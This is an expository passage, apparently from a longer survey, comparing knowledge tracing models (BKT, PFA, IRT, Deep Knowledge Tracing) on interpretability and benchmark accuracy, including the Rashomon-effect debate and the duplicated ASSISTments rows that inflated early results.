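If *c* is 0.25, a student whose ability equals the difficulty has a probability of 0.625 of answering correctly, and a student one unit above it has a probability of 0.80. A test is short, so IRT usually treats ability as fixed, although software can re-estimate it after each answer. A multidimensional version gives each student several abilities and each question a weight for each ability.

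### The recurrent network

In *Deep Knowledge Tracing* (2015), Piech, Bassen and colleagues objected that BKT's all-or-nothing view of understanding may be unrealistic and that exercises rarely involve just one concept. They used a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary called the hidden state. Their model's hidden state is a list of 200 numbers.

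With 50 skills, each answer enters the network as a list of 100 numbers, *x*, containing a single 1 and 99 zeros. The position of the 1 shows which skill the question tested and whether the answer was right. The network then computes a new hidden state *h* from this input and the previous hidden state:

*h*ₜ = tanh(*W*ₕₓ *x*ₜ + *W*ₕₕ *h*ₜ₋₁ + *b*ₕ)

Each *W* is a table of weights, *b* is a list of constants, and tanh squeezes every result into the range from −1 to 1. An output layer turns the hidden state into 50 probabilities, one for each skill:

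*y*ₜ = σ(*W*ᵧₕ *h*ₜ + *b*ᵧ)

When Mia answers her first fractions question correctly, the single 1 in the input selects one column of 200 weights from *W*ₕₓ, which shift the 200 numbers in the hidden state. Her wrong answer then selects a different column, and *W*ₕₕ mixes the result with what remains from the first answer. After each answer, all 50 predictions can change, including those for skills she has not practised. A training program sets the weights by starting from random values and repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the log-loss on past students' answers.

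In *How Deep is Knowledge Tracing?*, Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer (2016) count 200 parameters in BKT and roughly 250,000 in DKT for 50 skills. The DKT figure can be reconstructed from the size of the network. *W*ₕₓ has 100 × 200 = 20,000 weights, *W*ₕₕ has 200 × 200 = 40,000, and there are 200 constants. The version that Piech and colleagues found to work best, a long short-term memory network (LSTM), has four such sets because it uses gates to control what enters, leaves and stays in the hidden state. The four sets contain 240,800 parameters and the output layer adds 10,050, for a total of 250,850.

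| Model | What it carries forward about a student | Parameters for 50 skills |
|---|---|---|
| BKT | one probability per skill | 200 |
| PFA | counts of right and wrong answers per skill | 150 |
| IRT, simplest form | one ability | 50 difficulties |
| DKT | 200 numbers shared by all skills | about 250,000 |

### Why no single weight has a meaning

BKT's slip parameter measures how often pupils who know a skill still answer incorrectly, which a teacher might want to know. A typical weight in DKT determines how much, for example, the 17th number of the old hidden state contributes to the 84th number of the new one. Neither number has a definition outside the network. The weight's effect also depends on the other numbers in the same sum, on where the total falls on the tanh curve, and on how later steps use the result.

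Different sets of weights can produce identical predictions. In the simple version of the network, reversing the sign of a hidden number and of the weights that connect it to everything else leaves every prediction unchanged. A weight of 0.7 in one network may therefore be −0.7 in another that behaves identically. Swapping any two hidden numbers, together with their weights, also leaves the predictions unchanged. A weight's sign and position therefore depend partly on the random starting values, whereas a slip parameter of 0.10 could not be −0.10, because it is a probability.

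Ding and Larson provided more direct evidence in 2019. They trained only DKT's output layer, leaving the weights that build its hidden state at their random initial values, and still got a strong baseline, according to Vie and Kashima. Because those recurrent weights were random, interpreting them would reveal nothing about how students learn. Much of DKT's predictive accuracy apparently comes from training the output layer to extract useful information from a rich, arbitrary summary of the student's past.

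For each skill, DKT's output layer takes a weighted sum of the 200 hidden numbers, adds a constant and applies σ. Vie and Kashima note that this is almost exactly the formula of multidimensional IRT. The hidden numbers serve as abilities that change over time, but DKT computes them using some 240,000 weights, whereas IRT uses a fairly simple estimate. *A Survey of Knowledge Tracing* (2021) concludes that one cannot explicitly determine a student's level of mastery from the hidden state.

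Researchers can still study the network from outside. Piech and colleagues gave it a correct answer on exercise *i*, recorded the probability it then predicted of a correct answer on exercise *j*, and compared this with the probabilities for *j* after correct answers on other exercises. On simulated data with five hidden concepts, the resulting map of influences grouped the exercises perfectly by concept. On Khan Academy's eighth-grade mathematics data, it produced a plausible map of how topics depend on each other, though the researchers added the group labels by hand. Because the map shows how the network behaves after a single answer, not how it reached a particular prediction after Mia's 50th, it is a post-hoc explanation, and DKT remains a black box.

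### Four patterns that classic BKT misses

Khajah and colleagues asked what regularities in the data DKT might capture that BKT could not. They proposed four and checked two of them directly on records from ASSISTments, an online tutor for school mathematics.

Recent answers are more informative than old ones. A pupil who is distracted on one exercise is likely to be distracted on the next. BKT treats slips as independent, and its no-forgetting assumption makes it slow to react to a run of errors. Suppose Mia gives ten right answers and then seven wrong ones. With the parameters above, BKT still estimates a probability of 0.82 that she has mastered the skill and 0.77 that she will get the next exercise right. The mastery estimate falls below one half only after an eighth error, because eight slips in a row are then less likely than ten lucky guesses. Khajah and colleagues write that even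 a long run of errors cannot change the inferred state, which slightly overstates the problem. They compared BKT with a one-parameter model that predicts the next answer from a weighted average of past ones, with the weights halving about every five exercises. On the ASSISTments data, this crude model predicted reliably better than classic BKT.

The order of exercises across skills can also matter. A pupil may practise fractions three times and then decimals three times, or alternate between them. Khajah and colleagues cite psychological experiments in which alternating led to better results. BKT splits the record by skill, so it receives the same two sequences in both cases. DKT receives the full sequence and can in principle learn the difference, but it may learn it wrongly. When Piech and colleagues used a trained network to simulate students on five ASSISTments topics, practising in blocks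 gave clearly higher predicted knowledge after 30 exercises than mixing, the opposite of what those experiments found. Students in the data usually finish one skill before starting another, so the network probably had few mixed sequences to learn from.

DKT can also use similarities between skills. A pupil who has just learned to find where a line crosses the *x*-axis will probably soon manage the *y*-axis too. *Sparse Binary Representation Learning for Knowledge Tracing* (2025) notes that in BKT, mastery of one skill does not influence another, so BKT would not use Mia's answers on the first topic to predict her answers on the second. DKT uses the same hidden numbers for all skills, so a right answer on one can raise the prediction for the other. It can also work out from the answers which exercises belong together, without the skill labels that take experts a lot of time to assign.

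Finally, some students do better than others at almost everything. In the ASSISTments records, Khajah and colleagues found a correlation of 0.39 between students' average accuracy on the skills they had studied so far and their accuracy on the next one. BKT gives every student the same starting probability of knowing a new skill. DKT can keep track of a student's average performance, though perhaps not very well on its own. *Deep Knowledge Tracing and Dynamic Student Classification for Knowledge Tracing* (Minn, Yu and colleagues, 2018) improved the network's predictions by regularly sorting students into groups of similar ability and giving the network each student's group as an extra input.

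With suitable weights, DKT can reproduce BKT's predictions. Given unlimited data and perfect training, it should therefore never predict worse than BKT, and it will predict better wherever BKT's assumptions are false. When data is limited, those assumptions can help. A class of 30 pupils who each answer 100 questions produces 3,000 answers, or 15 for each of BKT's 200 parameters. DKT would have more than 80 weights for each answer, and could easily fit chance patterns in that class's answers. Piech and colleagues considered DKT suitable for online education but not for a small classroom.

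### Putting the patterns into a readable model

Once researchers have noticed these patterns, they can model each of them without a neural network. Khajah and colleagues extended BKT in three ways that other researchers had already suggested. They added a probability *F* of forgetting a skill between one exercise and the next, merged exercises that seemed to depend on the same skill, and gave each student an ability parameter that makes slips less likely and correct guesses more likely as it increases.

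Forgetting makes the largest difference to Mia's long run of errors. With *F* at 0.05, mastery can never come very close to 1. After ten right answers it is 0.94, and two wrong answers then reduce it to 0.26. Forgetting also restores some information about order. If Mia does two decimals exercises between two fractions exercises, she has three chances to forget fractions instead of one, and the probability of forgetting rises from 0.05 to 1 − 0.95³, or 0.14.

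The extended model predicted about as well as DKT on average across the four data sets that Khajah and colleagues tried. They conclude that DKT outperformed classic BKT because it could flexibly use fairly plain patterns, not because it discovered subtle new representations of the kind deep networks find in photographs or recorded speech. This seems reasonable, since the inputs in education already mean something to people, who can learn much more from a wrong answer to a fractions question than from a pixel.

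Improving BKT while keeping it readable took more human work. Researchers had to study the subject, guess what the model was missing and design a separate remedy for each gap, whereas DKT's designers could use a general-purpose network and let it find the patterns. This resembles the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck of expert systems, although here researchers needed a few general ideas about learning rather than thousands of rules. Until they have the right ideas, their readable model will predict less accurately than the network.

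As a compromise, Vie and Kashima kept a recurrent network but reduced its summary of the student to a single number, which they added to separate terms for the question's easiness, the skill, and the student's past successes and failures. In their tests, this model predicted better than standard DKT. A teacher could interpret every term except the network's number, and could at least see how much that number contributed to a prediction.

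### Breiman's two cultures

Statisticians had argued about the same choice long before DKT. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) described two cultures among statisticians. Those in the first, which he estimated at 98% of the profession, assume that a particular kind of process produced the data, estimate its parameters and draw conclusions from them. Those in the second treat the process as unknown and look for any function that predicts well on new cases. BKT belongs to the first culture because its equations are a theory of how pupils learn, while DKT belongs to the second.

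Breiman had come to prefer the second while working as a consultant. In one project he tried to predict ozone levels in Los Angeles 12 hours ahead from more than 450 weather variables, using large linear regressions, and failed because the final model raised too many false alarms. In another he used a decision tree to detect chlorine in chemical compounds, choosing among 1,500 yes/no questions drawn from chemists' knowledge, and classified 95% of the compounds correctly. When he described the tree to a prominent statistician, the statistician first asked what the model for the data was.

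Breiman's main complaint was that conclusions drawn from a fitted model are about the model's mechanism, not nature's, and may be wrong if the model imitates nature poorly. Different models can also fit about equally well while giving quite different explanations of the data. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which four people give different accounts of the same killing.

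Readable models are not exempt. Averaged over all pupils, BKT predicts that the share of right answers after *n* exercises will be

(1 − *S*) − (1 − *S* − *G*)(1 − *L*)(1 − *T*)ⁿ

With Mia's parameters this is 0.9 − 0.49 × 0.9ⁿ. Changing the guess parameter to 0.34 and initial mastery to 0.125 gives exactly the same formula, but the share of pupils who knew how to add fractions before they started falls from 30% to 12.5%. Both versions therefore fit the class's average learning curve equally well. Their predictions differ only when they take a pupil's individual answers into account. After one correct answer, the probability that the next will be right is 0.685 with the original parameters and 0.53 with the changed ones. A researcher has to check these predictions too before telling a headteacher how many pupils already knew the topic.

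Breiman also believed that accuracy and simplicity usually conflict, which he called the Occam dilemma. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores, replied that his readable models predicted as well as anything more complicated, and slightly better than a colleague's neural network. Breiman regarded this as an exception.

### From noise to a simple model

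Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that Breiman's two observations conflict. If many models predict about equally well, some are likely to be simple, so the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity should disappear where the Rashomon effect is strong.

"About equally well" can be defined with a tolerance ε, such as one percentage point of error. For a given family of models, the Rashomon set contains every model whose error is at most ε above that of the best one. The claim is that when outcomes are noisy, this set tends to be large enough to include a model that a person can read.

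*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes how noise can lead analysts to use simpler models. Suppose a college wants to predict dropout, but chance plays a large part: of two students with identical records, one may leave and the other stay. A model's error on a group of students then varies more from sample to sample, so its error on past students is a worse guide to its error on new ones, and complicated models overfit more easily. The analyst notices this when testing on new students and moves to a simpler family of models, such as trees with at most ten leaves. A larger share of the models in this smaller family comes close to the best.

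So far the argument shows only that noise pushes analysts towards simpler families. The researchers use a geometrical argument to show that a still simpler model will do. They treat every possible model as a point on a map, where the distance between two points is how much the models' predictions differ. The Rashomon set is a region of this map. If every point on the map is within one unit of a readable model, and four circles with a radius of one unit fit inside the region without overlapping, then each circle contains at least one readable model, so the region contains at least four.

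Noise also limits how accurately any model can predict. Suppose half of Mia's class have mastered fractions, and the tutor knows exactly which half. With a guess probability of 0.20 and a slip probability of 0.10, predictions based on this knowledge would have an AUC of only 0.85. If answers depend on nothing else, a neural network cannot do better. A lower limit leaves less room for one method to outperform another.

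Rudin first learned this from a project to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York. The data included records of cables from the 19th century and repair tickets typed by dispatchers. More complicated methods did not improve on logistic regression. But because the power company's engineers could understand the regression, they spotted problems in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions. According to *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed version of the data, so improving the data helped more than switching algorithms. Benchmark tests use fixed data, so they don't measure this advantage of readable models.

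The same article criticises a graph that the American defence research agency DARPA published in 2016, in which methods become less explainable as they become more accurate. The graph had no units on its axes and was not based on data, but its smooth curve may still have persuaded many people.

### "Probably" is not "always"

In 2018–19, Rudin argued cautiously that a large enough set of diverse models "probably" contains some that simpler functions can approximate. By 2025 she was describing the lack of a trade-off as the norm for noisy problems. The argument still depends on its assumptions, though, and each of them might fail.

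A large Rashomon set, the set of models that predict about equally well, does not necessarily contain a simple model. The set can be large but too narrow to contain a ball of models, and simple models may be sparse in that part of the model space. Suppose a student passes exactly when an odd number of ten yes/no facts are true, and all combinations are equally common. A decision tree that checks only nine of the facts does no better than tossing a coin, and one that checks all ten needs 1,024 leaves. School data are unlikely to follow such a rule, but the definition of a Rashomon set does not exclude it. Rudin and her colleagues acknowledge that the set can be extremely small when a complicated function determines the outcomes without noise.

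For the same reason, explaining a black box with a simple model is harder than replacing it with one. A trained DKT network's predictions are a fixed, complicated function with no noise, so a short rule list fitted to them will normally get some wrong. If researchers fit the rule list to the students' actual answers instead, its predictions can differ from the network's for many students and still be right equally often.

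Whether an outcome is noise also depends on what the model takes into account. Classic BKT treats every slip as pure chance. If slips come in runs because pupils get tired, a model that gives extra weight to the last few answers can predict some of the slips, and the ceiling of 0.85 no longer applies to it. To use noise as an argument for a simple model, one would have to know that the outcome stays unpredictable even with all the available inputs. Usually the only way to find out is to try a flexible model, and Rudin and her colleagues recommend starting with black boxes to establish how well one can predict.

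Larger data sets weaken part of the argument too. With 1,000 students in the test, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so two models one point apart may look equally good. The Khan Academy data that Piech and colleagues used contain 1.4 million answers. If those answers were independent, the standard error would be about 0.03 points (the real figure is higher because each student gives many answers). A gap of half a point would then be easy to detect, and complicated models would have enough data to learn real patterns. Each answer would be as noisy as before, but most of the uncertainty from having few students would be gone. The school must then decide whether half a point matters, based on costs rather than statistics.

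If the Rashomon set contains hundreds of short decision trees, they may flag different students for different reasons, which is awkward for anyone who wants a model that explains why students fail. Rudin and her colleagues see this as an opportunity because a school could pick the tree that makes most sense to its teachers or treats groups most fairly. But a student flagged by the chosen tree might reasonably object that another tree, just as accurate and readable, would not have flagged him. He can see why the tree flagged him, but the data did not require the school to use that tree.

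### Finding the simple model

Even if a good small tree exists, the usual way of growing trees may miss it. Suppose students drop out if their job clashes with their timetable. Half work in the evening and half during the day, and in each group half have evening classes and half have day classes. A tree with four leaves that splits students by job hours and then by class times would predict perfectly who drops out. But knowing only the job hours or only the class times does not help, so a program that chooses one split at a time finds no benefit in either. It may start instead with an irrelevant fact that looks slightly useful by chance.

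Rudin thinks the B that Breiman gave decision trees was really a grade for CART, the 1984 program Breiman helped create, which grows trees in this way. In their 2021 survey, Rudin and colleagues compare CART with a newer program, GOSDT, on a standard artificial test problem. CART's tree had 16 leaves and classified 69% of new cases correctly, while GOSDT's had nine leaves and classified 73% correctly. In this test, CART's faster method produced a tree that was both harder to read and less accurate.

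GOSDT and similar programs look for the tree that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of leaves)

If λ is 0.01, an extra leaf is worth having only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point, which for 1,000 students means ten fewer mistakes. Finding the best tree is computationally hard, and the time needed often grows exponentially with the number of variables. According to the 2021 survey, the best programs could handle thousands of cases and tens of yes/no variables within about ten minutes. A measurement such as a test score makes the search harder, because every possible cut-off becomes a separate yes/no variable. By 2025 Rudin was reporting that accurate small trees take seconds or minutes to find, even for large data sets.

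A college that uses whatever its statistics package offers may therefore see a trade-off that better software would remove. Adopting that software is still a practical difficulty, because someone has to know about it, prepare the data for it and decide what "readable" should mean. According to the 2018–19 article, many organisations employ nobody trained to do this.

Breiman and Rudin also seem to mean different things by "simple". Rudin would accept any model that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, including generalized additive models, which can fit curves. She suggests that Breiman was thinking only of linear models and CART trees, so both could be right about the models they had in mind. A wider definition makes an accurate model easier to find, but if the model's curves are as jagged as those Koike complained about, being able to read them may not help a teacher much.

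### Essays, images and long sequences

Rudin limits her claim mainly to tables in which every column means something by itself, such as attendance or last year's grade. In images, sound and raw text, a single value such as a pixel or letter carries almost no information, so the model has to build useful features from thousands of them. Neural networks are clearly ahead on such data, and the 2021 survey agrees. The survey adds that a network can classify a picture by comparing parts of it with parts of known examples, with about the same accuracy as an ordinary network. A person can look at those comparisons, but a deep network still computes the similarity scores, so such a model is not fully transparent.

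Rudin attributes this to the low noise in these tasks, since a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. This explains object recognition well, but it does not cover every use of raw data in education. Predicting dropout from a first-year student's essays, for example, combines raw text with a very noisy outcome. Because the outcome is noisy, a simple model might be enough, but raw text has no meaningful columns for it to use. The Rashomon argument does not settle such a case, because it is far from clear that any readable model of the words would predict nearly as well as a good neural one.

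Long sequences of answers fall in the middle. With 50 skills and two possible results, each step in Mia's record can take 100 forms, so there are 100¹⁰⁰ possible records of 100 answers, too many for any table to have a row for each. But each answer means something, and a researcher can summarise the sequence in a few columns, such as past successes on the skill, average accuracy on the last five questions, and time since the skill last came up. PFA uses the first of these, and the extended BKT captures some of the others.

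Once those columns exist, the sequence has become a table with noisy outcomes, and Rudin expects readable models to predict about as accurately as complex ones on such data. If the sequence contains useful information that no one has yet turned into a column, DKT should still predict more accurately.

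## Benchmark tests on practice data: predicting the next answer

Researchers test DKT and readable models on the same records to find out whether DKT captures anything the readable models miss. They usually take data from tutoring software, train each model on some of the students, and have it predict the other students' answers one at a time. The best-known data set comes from ASSISTments and covers the 2009–10 school year. The argument over DKT began with this data set, and mistakes in handling it explain a good part of the disagreement.

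### The 2015 result and a first correction

Piech and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.86 for DKT on this data set, against 0.67 for BKT. The best earlier result was 0.69, so DKT improved on it by about 25%. The margin above chance (an AUC of 0.5) nearly doubled, from 0.19 to 0.36.

Khajah and colleagues ran classic BKT on the same training and test students and got 0.73. This removes 0.06 of the 0.19 gap between the two models, or 31.6%, without any change to BKT. They suspect that Piech and colleagues computed AUC differently for the two models. One method pools the predictions for all skills and compares every right answer with every wrong one. The other computes a separate AUC for each skill and takes the average. Piech and colleagues' published code pools the predictions for DKT, but when Khajah and colleagues averaged over skills for BKT, they got a figure close to 0.67. (They also got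 close to it by treating all exercises as one skill, so the cause is not certain.)

The choice of method can change the AUC considerably. Suppose students give 100 answers on an easy skill, 90 of them right, and 100 on a hard skill, 30 of them right. A model ignores differences between students and predicts 0.9 for every answer on the easy skill and 0.3 for every answer on the hard one. Within each skill all its predictions are tied, so the average AUC is 0.5. Pooling the answers gives 120 × 80 = 9,600 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The model ranks 6,300 of them correctly and 300 wrongly, and 3,000 are tied, so the pooled AUC is 0.81. A model can therefore raise its pooled AUC by separating easy skills from hard ones, even if it uses no information about the students.

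Allowing for forgetting raised BKT's AUC to 0.83, only 0.03 below DKT's. With all three extensions that Khajah and colleagues tried, BKT beat DKT on simulated students (0.80 against 0.75) and scored about the same on records from a college engineering course (0.75 against 0.76) and Spanish lessons (0.85 against 0.84). Khajah and colleagues could not repeat the 2015 paper's other test on real students because they did not get permission to use the Khan Academy data.

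### Rows that give away the answer

A more serious problem with the ASSISTments file was that when a question tested several skills, the file had a separate row for each skill, all recording the same answer. A model that processes all skills together therefore receives the student's answer in one row and has to "predict" it in the next. Wilson, Karklin and colleagues (2016), in *Back to the basics*, estimate that these repeats make up about 25% of the rows. Xiong and colleagues also found the duplicates in 2016, according to *When is Deep Learning the Best Approach to Knowledge Tracing?* (Gervet, Schneider and colleagues, 2020). Classic BKT gains little from the duplicates because it puts each skill's rows into a separate sequence.

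Repeats in a quarter of the rows are enough to explain DKT's famous AUC of 0.86. Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.75 on ordinary rows and predicts every repeated row perfectly. It can then misrank a pair only if neither row is a repeat, which is true of 0.75 × 0.75, or 56%, of pairs. It gets a quarter of those wrong, or 14% of all pairs, so its AUC is 0.86. No real network would recognise every repeat, so the exact match is partly luck. But Wilson and colleagues reproduced the 0.86 when they trained their own network with the repeats left in, and DKT's advantage disappeared when they removed the repeats.

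In Xiong and colleagues' tests on the cleaned data, DKT scored 0.75, PFA 0.73 and BKT 0.63. DKT was still well ahead of BKT, but only 0.02 ahead of PFA, which is as readable as BKT. Much of the dispute had been about the size of DKT's lead over BKT, a single and rather weak readable model.

Wilson and colleagues compared DKT with IRT instead. They re-estimated each student's ability after every answer, and also tried a version in which questions built from the same template, or belonging to the same problem, have similar difficulties. This version had the highest AUC on all three of their data sets, which contained between about 350,000 and 3.7 million answers. However, DKT needed too much memory and computing time to handle individual questions in the two larger data sets, so the researchers gave it broader labels, such as the skill. IRT therefore had more detailed information. (Most of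 the researchers worked at Knewton, a company that sold adaptive-learning software and supplied one of the data sets.)

### Nine data sets

By then several readable models had matched DKT, but the studies used different data and compared different models. Gervet and colleagues tested the main models on the same nine data sets, predicting the answers of students who were not in the training data. Their best readable model was a logistic regression that adds up the difficulty of the question, the easiness of the skills it needs, and the student's past right and wrong answers, counted both on those skills and overall. The model uses the logarithm of each count (plus one), so the tenth success raises the prediction less than the first.

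| Data set | Answers | Answers per student (median) | Students per skill (median) | AUC, logistic regression | AUC, DKT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra I, 2005–06 | 607,025 | 581 | 86 | 0.831 | 0.821 |
| Bridge to Algebra, 2006–07 | 1,817,476 | 1,373 | 90 | 0.803 | 0.790 |
| ASSISTments 2009–10 | 278,868 | 32 | 243 | 0.772 | 0.757 |
| Spanish | 578,726 | 2,924 | 178 | 0.863 | 0.832 |
| ASSISTments 2012–13 | 2,711,602 | 59 | 398 | 0.751 | 0.771 |
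| ASSISTments 2015 | 658,887 | 31 | 1,143 | 0.702 | 0.731 |
| ASSISTments 2017 | 934,638 | 489 | 312 | 0.714 | 0.770 |
| Engineering statics | 189,297 | 635 | 202 | 0.819 | 0.829 |
| Squirrel AI mathematics | 6,003,641 | 154 | 1,825 | 0.765 | 0.772 |

Logistic regression wins on four data sets and DKT on five. On average, DKT is ahead by 0.786 to 0.780.

The amount of data explains part of the pattern, if it is measured by students per skill or question as well as by total answers. Bridge to Algebra has nearly ten times as many answers as the statics course, but they are spread over more than 129,000 questions, the typical question has only four students, and DKT overfits. To test this explanation, Gervet and colleagues trained both models on samples of different sizes from the Squirrel AI records. Logistic regression predicted better on samples of fewer than about a million answers, and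 DKT predicted better on larger ones.

DKT also does well when students work through the material in a fixed order, as in the statics course and ASSISTments 2017. A mistake on the first question of a familiar block may then predict mistakes on particular later ones. To check whether DKT was using the order of the answers or only information from other skills, Gervet and colleagues trained a separate network for each skill, with no access to the others. These networks still scored higher than logistic regression on ASSISTments 2017 (0.744 against 0.714) and statics (0.827 against 0.819). They scored lower than logistic regression on the 2012–13 and Squirrel AI data, so DKT's lead there depended on information from other skills. ASSISTments 2017 is also unusual because it records every attempt at a question, not only the first. With first attempts alone, DKT's lead shrank from 0.056 to 0.016.

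Logistic regression does better than DKT when students have long histories. The students in the Spanish data answered nearly 3,000 questions each, and DKT stopped improving after about 1,000, because recurrent networks tend to lose old information. Logistic regression uses a count of past successes, which still includes the oldest answers. DKT has the advantage with new students. On the Squirrel AI data, it came close to its best performance after 10 answers, while logistic regression needed 60.

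One experiment by Gervet and colleagues helps show whether DKT's advantage comes from information that nobody has yet put into a column. They added counts of recent successes and attempts within the last hour, day, week and month. On ASSISTments 2017, these columns barely improved logistic regression (from 0.714 to 0.717), but they raised a simple neural network from 0.713 to 0.761, closing most of the gap to DKT. The useful information was already in columns that people had thought of, but logistic regression could not use it because it only computes a weighted sum of its inputs. A readable model that allows inputs to interact, such as a small tree, might have done better, but they did not test one.

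DKT also benefited from expert labels, although its inventors had presented it as independent of them. It usually worked best when Gervet and colleagues gave it the skill labels of past questions and had it predict answers to individual questions. On the statics data, DKT scored 0.829 with this setup and 0.774 with the usual one, which predicts only at the level of skills. Most earlier studies had used the usual setup, so their results may understate DKT's accuracy.

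### Newer networks and results that do not repeat

Since DKT, researchers have proposed many other neural networks for the task. The most prominent use attention, the mechanism behind modern language models. The network compares the upcoming question with each past one and gives more weight to the answers that seem most relevant, instead of carrying forward a running summary. The first of these models, SAKT, had a reported AUC of 0.85 on ASSISTments 2015. Gervet and colleagues got 0.73 for both SAKT and DKT on that data set, and found SAKT no better than DKT on any of the nine they tested. They suspect that even the largest of these data sets is too small for a model to benefit from attention.

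Sarsa and colleagues looked at such discrepancies more systematically in *Empirical Evaluation of Deep Learning Models for Knowledge Tracing*. They retrained six neural models on public data and on new data from a programming course, varying the settings, random starting values and hardware. Neural models generally did better than traditional ones, "but not necessarily by much and not always". Very simple baselines sometimes beat the neural models, especially on accuracy. The choice of measure and the treatment of long answer sequences also affected the results. A new model's lead of a point or so over DKT is therefore weak evidence that its design is better.

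The benchmarks may also make neural models look better than they are. *Neural-Symbolic Knowledge Tracing* (Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Cui and colleagues, who found that several standard data sets, including ASSISTments 2009–10, contain very unequal numbers of right and wrong answers. The neural models did much worse on balanced versions of these data sets, which suggests that they had partly learned the distribution of answers rather than what students know.

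Neural networks may be better than IRT at identifying unreliable predictions, an advantage that a table of AUC values does not show. In *Knowing When to Defer*, Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) ran DKT and two attention models many times on the same student, each time switching off a random part of the network. They treated a prediction as uncertain if it varied a lot between runs. Setting aside the 20% most uncertain predictions for a teacher raised the AUC of the remainder by 1.9 to 2.4 points. When they used IRT to choose which predictions to set aside, the gain was only about 0.4 points. However, the test used one mathematics platform, and no teacher dealt with the deferred cases.

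### Better columns for logistic regression

Gervet and colleagues' finding that DKT outperforms logistic regression on large data sets applies to the inputs they gave the regression. In *Assessing the Performance of Online Students*, Schmucker, Wang and colleagues (2021) added more inputs to the same regression and tested it on four very large data sets with about 750,000 students in total. With the original inputs, the regression averaged an AUC of 0.767. Adding inputs computed from the answer records, such as the pattern of the last ten answers and the time between practice sessions, raised this to 0.784. Adding other records, such as videos watched, time taken and which topics are prerequisites for others, raised it to 0.805. Combining several regressions, for example by including one trained only on students who had just started, raised it to 0.808.

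Schmucker and colleagues report that the final model also outperformed the best neural networks. The step to 0.784 is the most relevant for comparing types of model, because standard DKT does not receive video or prerequisite records. Some of the later gains also depend on the platform. On data from Junyi Academy, a Taiwanese website, adding the part of the system where a question appeared as an input raised the AUC from 0.762 to 0.824. A neural network given the same information might also improve.

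Choosing columns by hand takes expertise, and Pavlik and Eglington (2023) automated the choice in *Automated Search Improves Logistic Knowledge Tracing*. (Pavlik is one of the inventors of PFA.) They computed a long list of candidates, such as counts of successes, averages that favour recent answers, and the time since the last practice, each for the student, the skill and the question. One of their two methods, LASSO, finds the weights *w* that minimise

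prediction error + λ Σ |*w*|

This works like GOSDT's penalty on leaves. A weight stays at zero unless its column improves the predictions enough, and a larger λ keeps fewer columns. The other method, stepwise search, adds or removes one group of terms at a time.

| AUC | ASSISTments 2012–13 | Statistics sentences | MATHia algebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASSO, about 100 features | 0.788 | 0.857 | 0.829 |
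| LASSO, about 25 features | 0.777 | 0.821 | 0.817 |
| Stepwise search | 0.759 | 0.859 | 0.812 |
| DKT | 0.773 | 0.752 | 0.825 |
| SAKT | 0.752 | 0.806 | 0.806 |

Logistic regression with about 100 features beats DKT on all three data sets. Pavlik and Eglington write that stepwise search also beats DKT on all three, but in their own results it does worse than DKT on two. Still, the stepwise model for the algebra data came within 0.013 of DKT with only about fifteen parameters.

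The largest gap, on the statistics sentences, is an unfair comparison because the logistic models received the time since the last practice and DKT did not. Forgetting mattered a lot in that experiment, in which adults filled in missing words after delays of up to three days. The ASSISTments result also has a possible flaw. One sentence suggests that the researchers graded question difficulty using the answers they then predicted, although another implies that they used only the training data, as they should have. On the algebra data, where neither problem seems important, the difference is 0.004.

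A model with 100 features is less transparent than one with 15, but someone can still add up its terms for a particular student. The larger LASSO models also spread one effect over several similar columns. In the statistics data, for instance, the program kept several versions of "time since last practice" with different rates of forgetting. For that dataset, raising λ until about 25 features remained made the model easier to interpret but reduced its AUC from 0.857 to 0.821.

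### Why BKT's score keeps changing

*One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models* (Meng, Zhang and Lin, 2026) tested BKT, PFA, DKT and three attention models on four data sets. The results seem at first to show the earlier gap again.

| AUC | ASSISTments 2009 | EdNet (test preparation, Korea) | DBE-KT22 (database course, Australia) | Junyi Academy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BKT | 0.567 | 0.571 | 0.514 | 0.508 |
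| PFA | 0.709 | 0.623 | 0.711 | 0.672 |
| DKT | 0.750 | 0.628 | 0.772 | 0.701 |
| SAKT | 0.734 | 0.622 | 0.770 | 0.686 |
| AKT | 0.730 | 0.597 | 0.766 | 0.684 |
| SAINT | 0.713 | 0.596 | 0.765 | 0.691 |

DKT, the oldest of the neural models, scored highest on every data set. PFA scored 0.005 to 0.061 lower, and on EdNet it beat all three attention models. The test used at most 200,000 records from each data set, which for EdNet meant only 352 students, so the attention models had little training data. PFA was the strongest readable model in the test, but on ASSISTments 2009–10 it had scored 0.048 lower than Gervet and colleagues' better logistic regression.

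BKT scores barely above chance on two of the data sets. Its ASSISTments score is also the lowest of several widely varying results for nominally the same model and school year.

| Test on ASSISTments 2009–10 | BKT | DKT |
|---|---|---|
| Piech and colleagues, 2015 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Khajah and colleagues, 2016 | 0.73 | not rerun for the comparison |
| Xiong and colleagues, 2016, cleaned data | 0.63 | 0.75 |
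| Meng and colleagues, 2026 | 0.567 | 0.750 |

Once researchers remove the repeated rows, DKT's AUC is consistently about 0.75, and Gervet and colleagues' result of 0.757 fits this pattern. BKT's AUC still varies between studies, partly because some researchers pool the AUC and others average it. They also select different students and records, and treat questions with several skills differently. Some may also have fitted the model badly, since Hooshyar and colleagues note that programs estimating BKT's parameters can reach poor solutions.

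BKT's AUC of 0.567 looks doubtful given its log-loss. In Meng and colleagues' ASSISTments data, 62.4% of the answers are correct. Predicting 0.624 every time would give a log-loss of 0.66, and a model with an AUC of 0.567 should do only slightly better. Yet they report a log-loss of 0.595 for BKT, almost the same as the 0.590 for PFA, which has an AUC of 0.709. Perhaps they averaged BKT's AUC over skills, or the test students differed from the rest. Either way, the AUC gap of 0.183 between BKT and DKT probably exaggerates how much predictive accuracy a school would lose by using BKT instead of DKT.

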